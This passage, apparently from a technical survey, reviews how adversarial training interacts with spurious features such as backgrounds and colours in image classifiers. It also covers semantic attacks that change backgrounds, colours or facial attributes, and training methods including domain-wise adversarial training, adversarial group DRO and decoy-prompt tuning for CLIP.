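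Moayeri and colleagues found the same effect when they changed the brightness of images instead of their colour. They also fine-tuned networks on the ImageNet-9 composites, then attacked each network using images with the same type of background it had been trained on. Networks trained and tested on informative backgrounds did better than those trained and tested on random backgrounds, and in nearly all cases the advantage was larger under attack than on clean images.

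These results contradict the claim that relying on a spurious feature always makes a model easier to attack, but they are consistent with the finding that other predictive features are fragile. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features and these fragile features may be of different kinds. The colour experiment did not test the networks on reversed colours, so it measures only what a network gains from the shortcut while the correlation holds.

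### Limits of the linear theory and the tests

The linear theory gives core and spurious features separate input coordinates. This is a reasonable approximation for an object in front of a background, because the two occupy different pixels. In the coloured digits, each inked pixel carries information about both shape and colour, so an attacker who erases a stroke weakens both cues. Moayeri and colleagues list this entanglement as a limitation, with colour as an example. Their analysis also concerns the best weights for the full distribution, not those that training would find from a limited number of images.

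The image tests used convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. They do not show whether adversarial training would make CLIP, or transformers with more pretraining, rely more on backgrounds. They also do not show whether adversarial prompt tuning, which adapts only a model's prompt, would have the same effect.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the norm. For ℓ2 training, nearly all the tests match the theory. The ℓ1 prediction rests on the linear model alone, since none of the networks was trained against ℓ1 attacks. For ℓ∞ training, the most common choice on small images, about half of the networks showed a larger background gap. The theory can explain this mixed result only if we assume that backgrounds have different scales in different tasks.

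### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) address the case that Moayeri and colleagues left unexplained. They model a classification task with two labels, y = ±1, and two features, one core and one spurious. In the simplest version, each feature is a single number with noise of variance 1. The core feature has mean yμ₁. The spurious feature has mean yμ₂ in a proportion ζ of the training data and −yμ₂ in the rest. In the test data, each of these two means occurs half of the time.

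They call the quantity m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ a feature's separability. It measures how far apart the two clusters of feature values are relative to the noise, and here it equals μ². Unlike in the linear regression above, the shortcut is useful here even in standard training, because the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, as shape does in the coloured digits.

How much harm this does depends strongly on how easily each feature separates the classes. With a correlation of 95%, and means of μ₁ = 1 for the core feature and μ₂ = 2 for the spurious one, the linear classifier with the highest training accuracy is right about 98% of the time when the spurious feature agrees with the label, but only 28% of the time when it does not. If the means are swapped, so that the core feature separates the classes more easily, the accuracy when the spurious feature disagrees with the label rises to 94%, even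 though the correlation is still 95%.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy. They fit a classifier to clean data, use it to perturb every training example once, and then fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. An ℓ∞ perturbation moves both features by ε in the direction that increases the first classifier's loss. An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight in that classifier. To compare the two fairly, they multiply the ℓ2 budget by the square root of the number of dimensions.

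Multiplying each feature by the label and averaging over the training data gives μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one, since the exceptions partly cancel the majority. The ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts ε from both averages, which reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion. For ε = 0.1, the averages change as follows.

| Correlation and means | Core average | Spurious average | Spurious average divided by core average |
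|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.70, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 1.8 → 1.7 | 1.80 → 1.89 |

For a classifier fitted by least squares, the relative weight of the spurious feature changes in the same proportion as the last column. This relative weight falls when (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is smaller than μ₁. At a correlation of 70%, that means it falls as long as the spurious feature's mean is less than 2.5 times the core feature's mean. At 95%, the limit is about 1.1 times.

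Wang and colleagues find the same pattern with classifiers that maximise accuracy. When the correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced test data over a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is strong, they improve accuracy if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one, and reduce it if the spurious feature is easier to separate.

For ℓ2 perturbations, they found no consistent improvement, and a loss when a strongly correlated spurious feature was also easier to separate than the core feature. The least-squares version suggests why. Exceptions to the correlation make the spurious feature noisier, so the first classifier gives it less weight than its average alone would justify. An ℓ2 attack then moves the spurious feature by a smaller proportion than the core feature, and its relative weight rises slightly.

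In experiments with artificial data, linear classifiers behaved as the calculations predicted, both when trained in two stages and when trained with a new perturbation at every step, as in ordinary adversarial training. These experiments are also a useful check on the mathematics, because the printed formula for a group's accuracy after perturbation cannot be correct: it can exceed 100%. The proof starts from an expression without this error.

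The main theoretical results use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, while the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, so the effects are small. In the first row of the table, the ratio would fall only from 0.400 to 0.394. Wang and colleagues also illustrate a budget of 1, where the classifier shifts towards whichever feature is easier to separate, but they did not test image classifiers. They explain that separability is hard to measure or control in real data.

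### How far the two theories agree

| Training attack and condition | Moayeri and colleagues, linear regression | Wang and colleagues, Gaussian mixture | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Harms at any feature scale | Not studied | Not tested |
| ℓ2 | Harms at any feature scale | Harms when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate; no consistent benefit otherwise | Larger background gap in 9 of 10 networks on ImageNet-9 and 10 of 10 on Waterbirds |
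| ℓ∞, spurious feature larger or easier to separate | Harms | Harms under a strong correlation; can help under a moderate one | Mixed: larger gap in 5 of 10 networks on ImageNet-9 and 6 of 10 on Waterbirds, with feature scale unknown |
| ℓ∞, core feature larger or easier to separate | Leaves the shortcut unused | Helps, even under a strong correlation | As above |

Both theories predict that ℓ2 training carries the greater risk, and that ℓ∞ training does harm when a strongly correlated shortcut is also the larger feature. They differ on whether ℓ∞ training can reduce reliance on a shortcut, mostly because they differ on whether standard training already relies on it. In the regression model, standard training does not use the spurious feature, so adversarial training has no reliance to reduce, whereas the standard classifier in the Gaussian mixture does use it. Most image classifiers resemble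 the Gaussian mixture case, since standard training on Waterbirds or ImageNet makes them depend on backgrounds. This may explain why some ℓ∞-trained networks had smaller background gaps than standard ones.

The two theories also differ in which feature properties matter. Scale is how far a feature moves compared with the attack budget, while separability is how far apart its clusters are compared with its own noise. In their main results, Wang and colleagues give every feature the same noise, so the larger feature is always easier to separate. In photographs, however, a landscape may change thousands of pixels, which makes it a large feature, yet vary so much within a class that it separates the classes poorly. Under the regression theory, ℓ∞ training should favour such a background, but the published results of Wang and colleagues do not cover this case.

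## Attacks that change the background, colour or facial attribute

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing both prepare a classifier for an attacker who can change every pixel, but only slightly. Attackers can often change an image much more than these methods allow for without changing its true label. For example, a seller can photograph a product against a different background, and a person can dye their hair or put on glasses.

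### Pixel-level and scene-level attackers

A pixel-level attacker must stay within an attack budget. A scene-level attacker may replace an image x with any image x′ from a set S(x) that shows the same object with a different background, colouring or attribute. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, define the limit by human judgement: a person must still give the altered image its original label, while the model gives it another. A model withstands the attack on an image with label y if

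$$f(x')=y\quad\text{for every }x'\in S(x)$$

and its accuracy under attack is the share of test images for which this holds.

An attacker who knows a model's shortcut can exploit it without access to the model's weights. In the coloured digits, the attacker only needs to know that red goes with "high". S(x) contains a red and a green version of each digit. A model that uses only colour always gets one of the two wrong, so its accuracy under attack is 0%. This is lower than its 10% accuracy in the reversed test domain, where colour still agrees with some of the labels. The attack does not reduce the accuracy of a model that uses only shape.

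In the linear margin example, a scene-level attacker who can reverse an input's spurious feature without changing its core feature can produce the same inputs as the reversed domain. The model with weights (1, 2) best resisted small perturbations in the old domain, but it is the easiest to fool with this attack, and its accuracy falls to 9.0%. The core-only model, which was the least resistant to small perturbations, stays at 84.1% accuracy.

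A norm-bounded defence does not guarantee robustness to such a change, because its guarantee covers only changes within a set radius, and the distance between a red digit and its green version is far larger. Robustness to scene changes does not ensure robustness to small pixel changes either. A network that receives only greyscale images can be unaffected by a swap of red and green and still fail when an attacker alters many pixels slightly.

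### What a successful edit proves

A classifier may fail on a cow pasted onto a beach because it has learned to associate beaches with other animals, or because the picture has cut edges, odd lighting or colours unlike anything in its training data. Only the first cause involves reliance on a training correlation, and an attack's success rate does not distinguish between the two.

For backgrounds, the best control is to swap in the background from another image of the same class, as in the Mixed-Same images. If a model misclassifies a cow on a beach but not on the pasture from another cow photograph, the error comes from what the background shows. The direction of the errors also helps identify a shortcut, because a shortcut should push the prediction towards the class that usually goes with the new background, colour or attribute, while an image that is merely strange could push it towards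 any class.

### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

Xiao and colleagues searched for the most harmful backgrounds for a ResNet-50 trained on an enlarged version of ImageNet-9. They combined each cut-out object with backgrounds from photographs of other classes and counted a success only if the network predicted the background's class. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background succeeded. Few backgrounds were as effective as one insect background, which made the network predict "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects. All the insect backgrounds together did so for 66.55%.

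The same network still classified 75.6% of the objects correctly when the background was random instead of chosen. Misleading backgrounds are even rarer in the original photographs. For a network trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 set, the background changed an otherwise correct prediction to the background's class in only about 3% of the test images. Results on an ordinary test set therefore reveal little about the errors an attacker could cause by choosing the background.

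Counting only errors towards the background's class links the result to learned associations, but not conclusively, because a search through many backgrounds will sometimes produce that class by chance. The missing control is an equally thorough search through backgrounds from the object's own class, counting every error. Xiao and colleagues report same-class swaps only for randomly chosen backgrounds, where the network scored 89.9%.

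Their retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that the training correlation matters. They trained one network on Mixed-Same images, which have matching backgrounds, and another on Mixed-Rand images, which have random ones. Both networks saw rough edges during training because both sets of images were cut and pasted.

| Training images | Tested on Mixed-Same | Tested on Mixed-Rand | Tested on Mixed-Next |
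|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Same | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |

The first network loses 29 points when every background matches the wrong class, while the second loses almost none. The networks differ only in whether backgrounds predicted the label during training, so that correlation must account for nearly all of the first network's loss. Xiao and colleagues did not report an adversarial search against the second network, so their results don't show how much of the 87.5% has the same cause.

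### Generated backgrounds

With an image generator, an attacker doesn't need to find a suitable photograph. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) used a mask to preserve the object and generated a new background around it. Some backgrounds followed a written description. To make the adversarial ones, they adjusted the generator's inputs until a standard ResNet-50 made mistakes. They tested 1,000 images from 500 ImageNet classes on seven standard classifiers, seven versions of CLIP and seven of EVA-CLIP, a variant of CLIP with more stable large-scale training.

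| Background | Standard classifiers | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Generated from the class name | 94.7% | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Generated from a caption of the original image | 91.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Colour | 83.4% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Texture | 81.6% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

The fairest baseline for the adversarial backgrounds is the row for backgrounds generated from captions, because the adversarial search started from the same captions. Compared with that baseline, the adversarial backgrounds lowered the standard classifiers' accuracy by 69 points. ResNet-50, the direct target, fell to 2.0%. The other six averaged about 25%, so the backgrounds exploit more than a flaw in one network.

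The class-name backgrounds are close to a same-class swap, and the results on them suggest that the generation process itself does little damage. They are not a clean control, though, because a generator asked for "a picture of a" certain class may add features of that class to the background, which would make the image easier to classify. CLIP's accuracy rose on these images, and Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder.

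The adversarial backgrounds do more than remove helpful context. With the background masked out, the standard classifiers still averaged 84.4% accuracy, so the new backgrounds must have supplied misleading evidence. They need not have resembled familiar scenes to do this, because the search could use any pattern the generator could produce. When Malik and colleagues inspected the misclassified images, they mainly attributed the errors to complex background patterns, not stray objects from other classes. This fits sensitivity to unusual images at least as well as it fits a learned link between, say, pasture and cows. Showing the models each background alone would help separate these explanations. If the wrong label came from a learned scene, the background alone should usually get that label too, and people should recognise the connection between them.

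The same experiment tested whether norm-bounded defences help. Across 24 adversarially trained networks, accuracy on the adversarial backgrounds ranged from 10.7% to 32.0%, no better overall than the standard classifiers that the attack had not targeted. Within each family, training with larger ℓ∞ budgets mostly raised this accuracy but considerably lowered accuracy on the original images. Plain colour backgrounds also reduced accuracy more for the adversarially trained networks than for the standard ones. The standard ResNet-50 fell from 98.5% to 88.2%, while one trained with the smallest ℓ∞ budget fell from 95.2% to 70.8%, in line with the larger background gaps that Moayeri and colleagues found for many such networks.

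### Changes of colour

Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels in an image by the same amounts and kept each pixel's brightness, defined as the largest of its red, green and blue values. The shapes stay visible, but a brown horse may turn purple. They allowed up to 1,000 random shifts for each CIFAR-10 image and counted an error if any of them made the model misclassify the image.

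In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) limited the change more tightly. Their attack applies one function to the colours of the whole image, so pixels of the same colour still match afterwards. It changes each colour only slightly and changes similar colours in similar ways. Uniform changes are harder to notice than scattered ones, so the attacker can make them larger. In one version, each colour value could change by up to 0.1, about three times the common pixel limit of 8/255. The table uses the stronger version, which measures colour differences roughly as people perceive them.

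| Study | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under colour attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Standard training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Training with random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |
| Laidlaw and Feizi | Standard training | 92.2% | 3.0% |
| Laidlaw and Feizi | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 84.8% | 50.6% |
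| Laidlaw and Feizi | TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Laidlaw and Feizi | Standard training on greyscale images | 88.3% | 4.1% |

Adversarial training against pixel changes was almost useless against Hosseini and Poovendran's attack but quite helpful against Laidlaw and Feizi's. The size of the colour change probably explains most of this difference. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack could turn red into green, which changes two colour values by as much as 1, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi's stayed much closer to the original image. A norm-bounded defence can therefore have some effect beyond its budget, but this effect weakens as the changes get larger and is not guaranteed.

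Robustness also weakens when an attacker combines pixel and colour changes. For example, an attacker might be allowed to darken a whole image by 20% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. Two grey pixels with the value 0.8 would both darken to 0.64, and the attacker could then raise one of them to 0.67. The pixel change alone could not produce this result because the other pixel has moved by 0.16, and darkening alone could not because it keeps equal pixels equal. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that the combination always reaches images that neither attack could reach separately, unless the original is very dark. In their tests, the TRADES model kept 53.6% accuracy under pixel changes and 59.2% under colour changes, but only 22.0% under both.

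The greyscale network in the last row of the table serves as a control. It cannot have learned that frogs are green, yet the attack was almost as successful against it, using brightness alone. High success against an ordinary network is therefore no evidence that the network relies on a link between class and hue. With the coloured digits, however, the weakness disappears when colour is removed.

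Hosseini and Poovendran's result is also ambiguous. A single random hue shift fooled the standard model on just over 14% of images, so most of its failures required a search. Training with random shifts helped a great deal, but this could be because it breaks any link between colour and label or because it makes strange colours familiar. A better test would recolour an object in two ways, with colours common in its own class and with colours typical of another, keeping the size of the change equal. If the model relied on colour, the second version should cause more errors, mostly misclassifications as that other class.

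Later colour attacks are designed to produce more natural images. *ColorFool* (2019) recolours regions such as sky or skin according to which colours people tend to accept, and reports success even against adversarially trained classifiers. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) uses a library of colour distributions to guide its changes. This reduces the problem of unusual images but doesn't remove it, because colours that are natural for a picture as a whole can still be wrong for a particular object. *SCOOTER* (2025) used human raters to test whether people accept the results of several colour attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's, and screened out participants with colour blindness.

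### Changes of facial attributes

For faces, an attacker can use a generator with a control for each attribute, such as age or glasses. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier that labels CelebA portraits as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. They edited 500 test images and searched for the attribute settings that caused an error, while the generator was supposed to preserve the rest of the face. Accuracy fell to 52% when they could change only eyeglasses, 35% when they could change only age, and 14% when they could change only nose shape. When they could change three attributes together, it fell to between 1% and 3%.

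This looks like shortcut learning, and glasses may well correlate with gender in CelebA. But the study does not relate attack success for each attribute to that attribute's correlation with the label in the training data. Nose shape is also doubtful as a spurious feature, since it may carry real information about the label.

Random edits to a single attribute did much less harm than the directed search. When Joshi and colleagues tried ten random settings for each face and kept the worst, accuracy stayed between 89% and 96%. Ten settings should cover the range of a single control fairly well, so the directed search may have succeeded by pushing the control to extreme values that produce unnatural faces. The outcome also depended on the generator. With a different generator and five attributes, random settings reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the directed search reduced it only to 70.4%.

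One check would be to add glasses to images of men and women separately. If the classifier has learned that glasses suggest a man, adding them should cause errors on women and make correct predictions on men more confident. If accuracy fell equally for both, that would suggest the edit itself causes the errors. Repeating the attack on a classifier trained on data in which the same share of men and women wear glasses would test directly whether the training correlation is responsible.

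In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show how misleading the success rate of an attribute attack can be. They attacked face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person, and tried to make the system accept a face as a particular other person's. Using 1,280 people from CelebA, they edited one of 17 attributes at a time, such as hair colour or a smile, none of which changes identity.

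Moving the attribute control alone fooled one network on 0.08% of the faces. Success rose to roughly 100% when the attacker could instead blend the generator's internal representations of the original and edited faces with a separate weight for every entry, which gives the attacker thousands of numbers to adjust instead of one. The edited picture still shows, say, blond hair, but the tuned details fool the system rather than the hair colour, much as in a pixel-level attack.

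Passing for a specific stranger is much harder than not being recognised, so the low figure for plain edits does not prove that the networks ignore hair colour. Verification is also a poor test of shortcuts, since no attribute in it predicts a fixed label. The attack confirms the limits of norm-bounded defences. An adversarially trained system had 46.7% accuracy against a standard pixel attack and 10% against this one. The altered faces also fooled a commercial verification service in 67.7% of attempts, without any prior queries to it, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel-level attack in the comparison.

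### Vision-language models and robots

Newer models still depend on backgrounds, although the most recent tests measure ordinary mismatches rather than deliberate attacks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted ImageNet objects onto backgrounds taken from images of increasingly dissimilar objects. They measured the similarity of two classes by how close together ten trained classifiers place them. All 35 models they tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the most similar and most dissimilar backgrounds.

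The design extends the same-class swap into a scale. Every image is a composite, so cutting and pasting cannot by itself explain why accuracy falls along the scale. The decline remained after Bersch and colleagues corrected for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. It also remained when they corrected for visible edges in a separate sample of 30,000 images. Tests on backgrounds without any object gave further evidence that models learn to associate backgrounds with classes. Six representative models predicted the missing object's class in 13.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes.

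Accuracy fell with most backgrounds as the mismatch between object and background grew, but it rose with a minority of them, more often human surroundings than natural ones. The decline also depends on how similarity is measured, as distances from a dictionary-based hierarchy of concepts and from CLIP's text encoder gave different curves. An object placed in an unrelated scene may also differ from it in lighting or perspective, and the corrections cannot fully remove these differences.

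Bersch and colleagues identified part of how the background causes errors in one vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and combines them into a single prediction. In some errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the combined prediction did not. A rule that used the positions of these patches to choose between the two leading classes raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to set the rule. However, most of the decline in accuracy came from images in which few patches identified the object.

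For models that answer in free text, the evidence about pixel-level attacks is more direct. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that small perturbations of an image can change the descriptions several open-source models generate. This shows that the older weakness persists, but the paper does not test whether the models rely on scenes or colours.

A changed background can make a robot's action fail. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested robot models with one object on a table and an instruction that named it. Only the surroundings varied, with 50 trials per model for each background. Changes to the tabletop affected performance most, and adding a dinosaur backdrop behind a new tablecloth made no noticeable further difference. A version of π0 that received images with the target object's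 surroundings suppressed lost little performance when the background changed. The paper attributes the weakness to overfitting to backgrounds, but an unfamiliar tablecloth could also disrupt a robot that had learned no link between table and task. Testing with tabletops from the training data, one from demonstrations of the same task and one from demonstrations of another, would distinguish between the two explanations.

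## Training methods that address both problems

To stay robust in a new domain, a classifier must rely on features that still predict the label there, and small perturbations must not change its answers. Adversarial training targets small perturbations, IRM targets the choice of features, and GLEAN targets both. Researchers have tried several other approaches but usually measured only one of the two properties.

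### One perturbation per domain

Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image. Domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), proposed by Xin and colleagues, computes one for each training domain and adds it to every image from that domain, so each image must be labelled with its domain. At each step, DAT draws a batch from one domain and changes that domain's perturbation slightly to raise the batch's average loss. It shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds a size limit, adds it to the whole batch, and updates the network to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The perturbation carries over to the domain's next batch, so it gradually adapts to what the domain's images have in common.

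Xin and colleagues designed this method with backgrounds in mind. Photographs from a domain called "on grass" share large green areas, while the animals in them differ in shape and position. A single perturbation applied to all the photographs can disturb the grass but can't match the outline of every animal, so the network should learn to rely less on the grass.

For a small budget ε, the two kinds of adversarial training add different penalties to the standard loss:

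$$\text{per image: }\;\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L\big\|,\qquad \text{per domain: }\;\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_d\,\nabla_x L\big\|$$

DAT averages the gradients over domain d before taking the norm, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. Xin and colleagues show that the IRM penalty has a similar form, except that it multiplies each image's gradient by the image itself before averaging.

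That multiplication matters for the coloured digits. A linear model that uses only colour might output 1.73 and −1.73. IRM penalises this model because its confidence is wrong in both training domains. The DAT penalty is zero because a shared perturbation shifts all scores by the same amount, which helps one label as much as it harms the other. If DAT reduces reliance on colour, the cause must therefore be the network's nonlinearity or perturbations too large for this approximation. The experiments on these digits included ℓ2 budgets of up to 100, far more than recolouring requires.

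They compared DAT with other methods on Colored MNIST and on NICO, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts:

| Training method | Colored MNIST | NICO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Adversarial, per image | 57.9% | 70.5% |
| DAT | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% |

These are clean accuracies in new domains. Xin and colleagues did not attack the networks, so the results do not show whether DAT makes them resistant to perturbations after a shift.

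The Colored MNIST figures are also averages over three experiments, each with a different test domain. When the test domain had the reversed correlation, DAT reached 47.5% and standard training 30.0%. In the other two experiments, DAT reached 78.5% and 79.3%, more than the 75% possible from shape alone, so those networks still used colour.

Even the 47.5% depends on choosing the best training run by its accuracy in the test domain, which a developer could not do without data from that domain. Choosing runs using only data from the training domains lowered DAT to 10.2% and standard training to 10.0%. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, reports 10.1% for IRM under the same rule. A network that follows colour scores better on training-domain data than one that follows shape, so this rule tends to select one that follows colour.

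On NICO, DAT beat standard training by half a point, which is less than the reported uncertainty of about 1.6 points. The gain was also small in training on Mixed-Same images and testing on Mixed-Rand ones, where DAT scored 72.6% and standard training 71.9%. That experiment had only one training domain, so every image received the same perturbation.

### Worst-group training under attack

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds and CelebA, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, add an attack on each image:

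$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

P_g is the distribution of images in group g. The method needs a group label for every training image, such as the background behind a bird. It gives each group a weight and raises that weight exponentially with the group's loss under attack. Groups with larger weights have more influence on the network's updates.

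The weight also controls the attack's step size, so the hardest groups receive the strongest attacks. If all four groups have a weight of 0.25, five steps are enough to use the full ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. In a group with a weight of 0.05, five steps reach only about a third of that budget.

| Set | Training method | Clean, average | Clean, worst group | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
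| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Waterbirds | Adversarial | 97.3% | 75.2% | 38.3% | 55.5% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 96.4% | 86.2% | 0.6% | 17.8% |
| Waterbirds | Adversarial group DRO | 96.0% | 89.1% | 33.6% | 64.5% |
| CelebA | Standard | 95.8% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 1.6% |
| CelebA | Adversarial | 96.0% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 37.7% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 94.8% | 86.6% | 36.1% | 5.5% |
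| CelebA | Adversarial group DRO | 95.2% | 86.6% | 93.5% | 83.8% |

The CelebA results show why a method has to address both problems. Group DRO alone protects the worst group on clean images but gives it almost no protection under attack. Adversarial training alone has the highest average accuracy under attack, but only 37.7% accuracy in the worst group. That group has little effect on the average because about 87% of the test faces are not blond. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combined method loses 1.6 points on average and gains 46 in the worst group.

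Worst-group accuracy under attack is also a lower limit on average robust accuracy when the correlation reverses, provided that only the group sizes change and the images within each group stay the same. For CelebA, this limit would be 83.8% under the same attack, even if most blond people in the new domain were men.

The Waterbirds results under attack are less reliable. In all four rows, the average accuracy over groups is lower than the accuracy of the worst group, which is impossible if both figures describe the same models under the same test. Chiu and Ma may have taken the two columns from different stages of training or used different attacks. The methods still rank in the same order by worst-group accuracy as they do on CelebA. The attack budget was also small, a quarter of the common 8/255, which Chiu and Ma tried only on CIFAR-10.

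### Training on learned changes of colour and background

No practical norm budget includes recolouring. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) replaces the norm limit with a model of how images vary naturally. The model G turns an image x into a version with, for example, another background colour, which the setting δ controls. Training then searches for the settings that cause the highest loss:

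$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

A developer can write G by hand if the variation is known, or train a generative network on unlabelled images to serve as G. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this method and a later one for training on several domains.

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the later method and applies it to Colored MNIST. The learned model turned a red 5 into a green 5, and training limited how much the classifier's output could differ between an image and its transformed version. Average accuracy over the three test domains was 68.5%, nearly 30 points above every other method in the comparison.

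This is almost the same as DAT's 68.4%, but it is stronger evidence because, according to Robey, the experimenters selected models by holding out one training domain at a time, without using the test domain. Under that rule, the DomainBed results average 34.2% for standard training and 36.3% for IRM.

The method suits the coloured digits because both colours appear in the training images and a generator can learn to swap them. It can't prepare a classifier for a variation that is missing from both the data and the developer's design. A flawed generator could also change a digit's shape, which would train the classifier to ignore part of the core feature. The 68.5%, like DAT's figure, is clean accuracy.

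*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by combining random variations with a search for harmful ones. It tests the result on corrupted images of traffic signs, not on a reversed shortcut.

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut out the object in each training image and use an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. They first train the network to represent the same object similarly on different backgrounds, then use group DRO to train it to classify. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for standard training and 91.6% for group DRO without generated images.

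When Yadav and colleagues skipped the first stage and used the generated images only for group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, so the extra backgrounds alone did not improve on ordinary group DRO. The full method had a larger advantage on MetaShift, another dataset with misleading contexts, at 81.7% against 67.1%. The method still needs group labels, and the experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

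### Decoy prompts for CLIP

CLIP compares an image with text such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from a few labelled images and leaves CLIP unchanged. Adversarial prompt tuning learns these vectors from attacked images.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that this can reduce robustness on classes outside the training data. As training continued, the loss under attack stayed stable or fell for the training classes but rose for new ones. They attribute the rise to shortcuts that help against attacks on the training classes but not on other classes.

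They illustrate the problem with one core and one spurious feature. The class averages are (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the spurious feature then reverses. Adversarial prompt tuning relied mostly on the spurious feature and had 0% robust accuracy after the reversal. The averages have the same proportions as in the earlier linear margin example, where the weights (1, 2) failed after the reversal even without an attack.

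ADAPT, the proposed remedy, trains a target prompt alongside several decoy prompts. Both kinds learn to classify the same attacked images, but an extra loss term pushes the decoys away from the hand-written prompt, so that they pick up shortcuts. The target prompt has the loss

$$L_{\text{target}}=L_{\text{class}}+\beta\,\|t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar t,\bar t_{\text{decoy}})$$

Here t contains CLIP's representations of the class texts under the target prompt, and t_H contains those under the hand-written prompt. A bar marks an average over classes. The second term keeps the target prompt close to the hand-written one, and the third term penalises similarity to the decoys. After training, only the target prompt remains, so classification takes no longer than with ordinary prompt tuning.

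Chen and colleagues split the classes of eleven datasets into training classes and new classes. All methods started from an adversarially trained version of CLIP, and the attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Method | Training classes, clean | Training classes, attacked | New classes, clean | New classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt tuning | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| Adversarial prompt tuning | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
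| ADAPT | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% |

ADAPT recovers most of the robustness that prompt tuning loses on new classes, but does slightly worse on those classes than the untuned model. A version that also tunes vectors on the image side reached 17.8%.

The decoys account for only part of the improvement. They affect the target prompt only through the third term. Robust accuracy on new classes was 13.2% without that term and 12.5% without the pull towards the hand-written prompt. An attack that used the decoys to choose promising wrong classes lowered ADAPT's robust accuracy on new classes from 15.7% to 13.7%.

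Chen and colleagues also prove that shortcuts cannot change ADAPT's predictions if the class texts contain little shortcut information and stay close enough to the hand-written ones. Training does not ensure the first condition, because the third term compares only averages over classes. If one class's text leans towards a shortcut and another's leans equally far away from it, the two cancel out in the average, but the difference between them still influences the prediction.

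The proof also assumes that the hand-written prompts are free of shortcuts. Zaazou and Thomas found that, with hand-written prompts, CLIP did little better than guessing in its worst group on Waterbirds. If that weakness comes partly from a link between birds and backgrounds, staying close to the hand-written prompt could preserve it.

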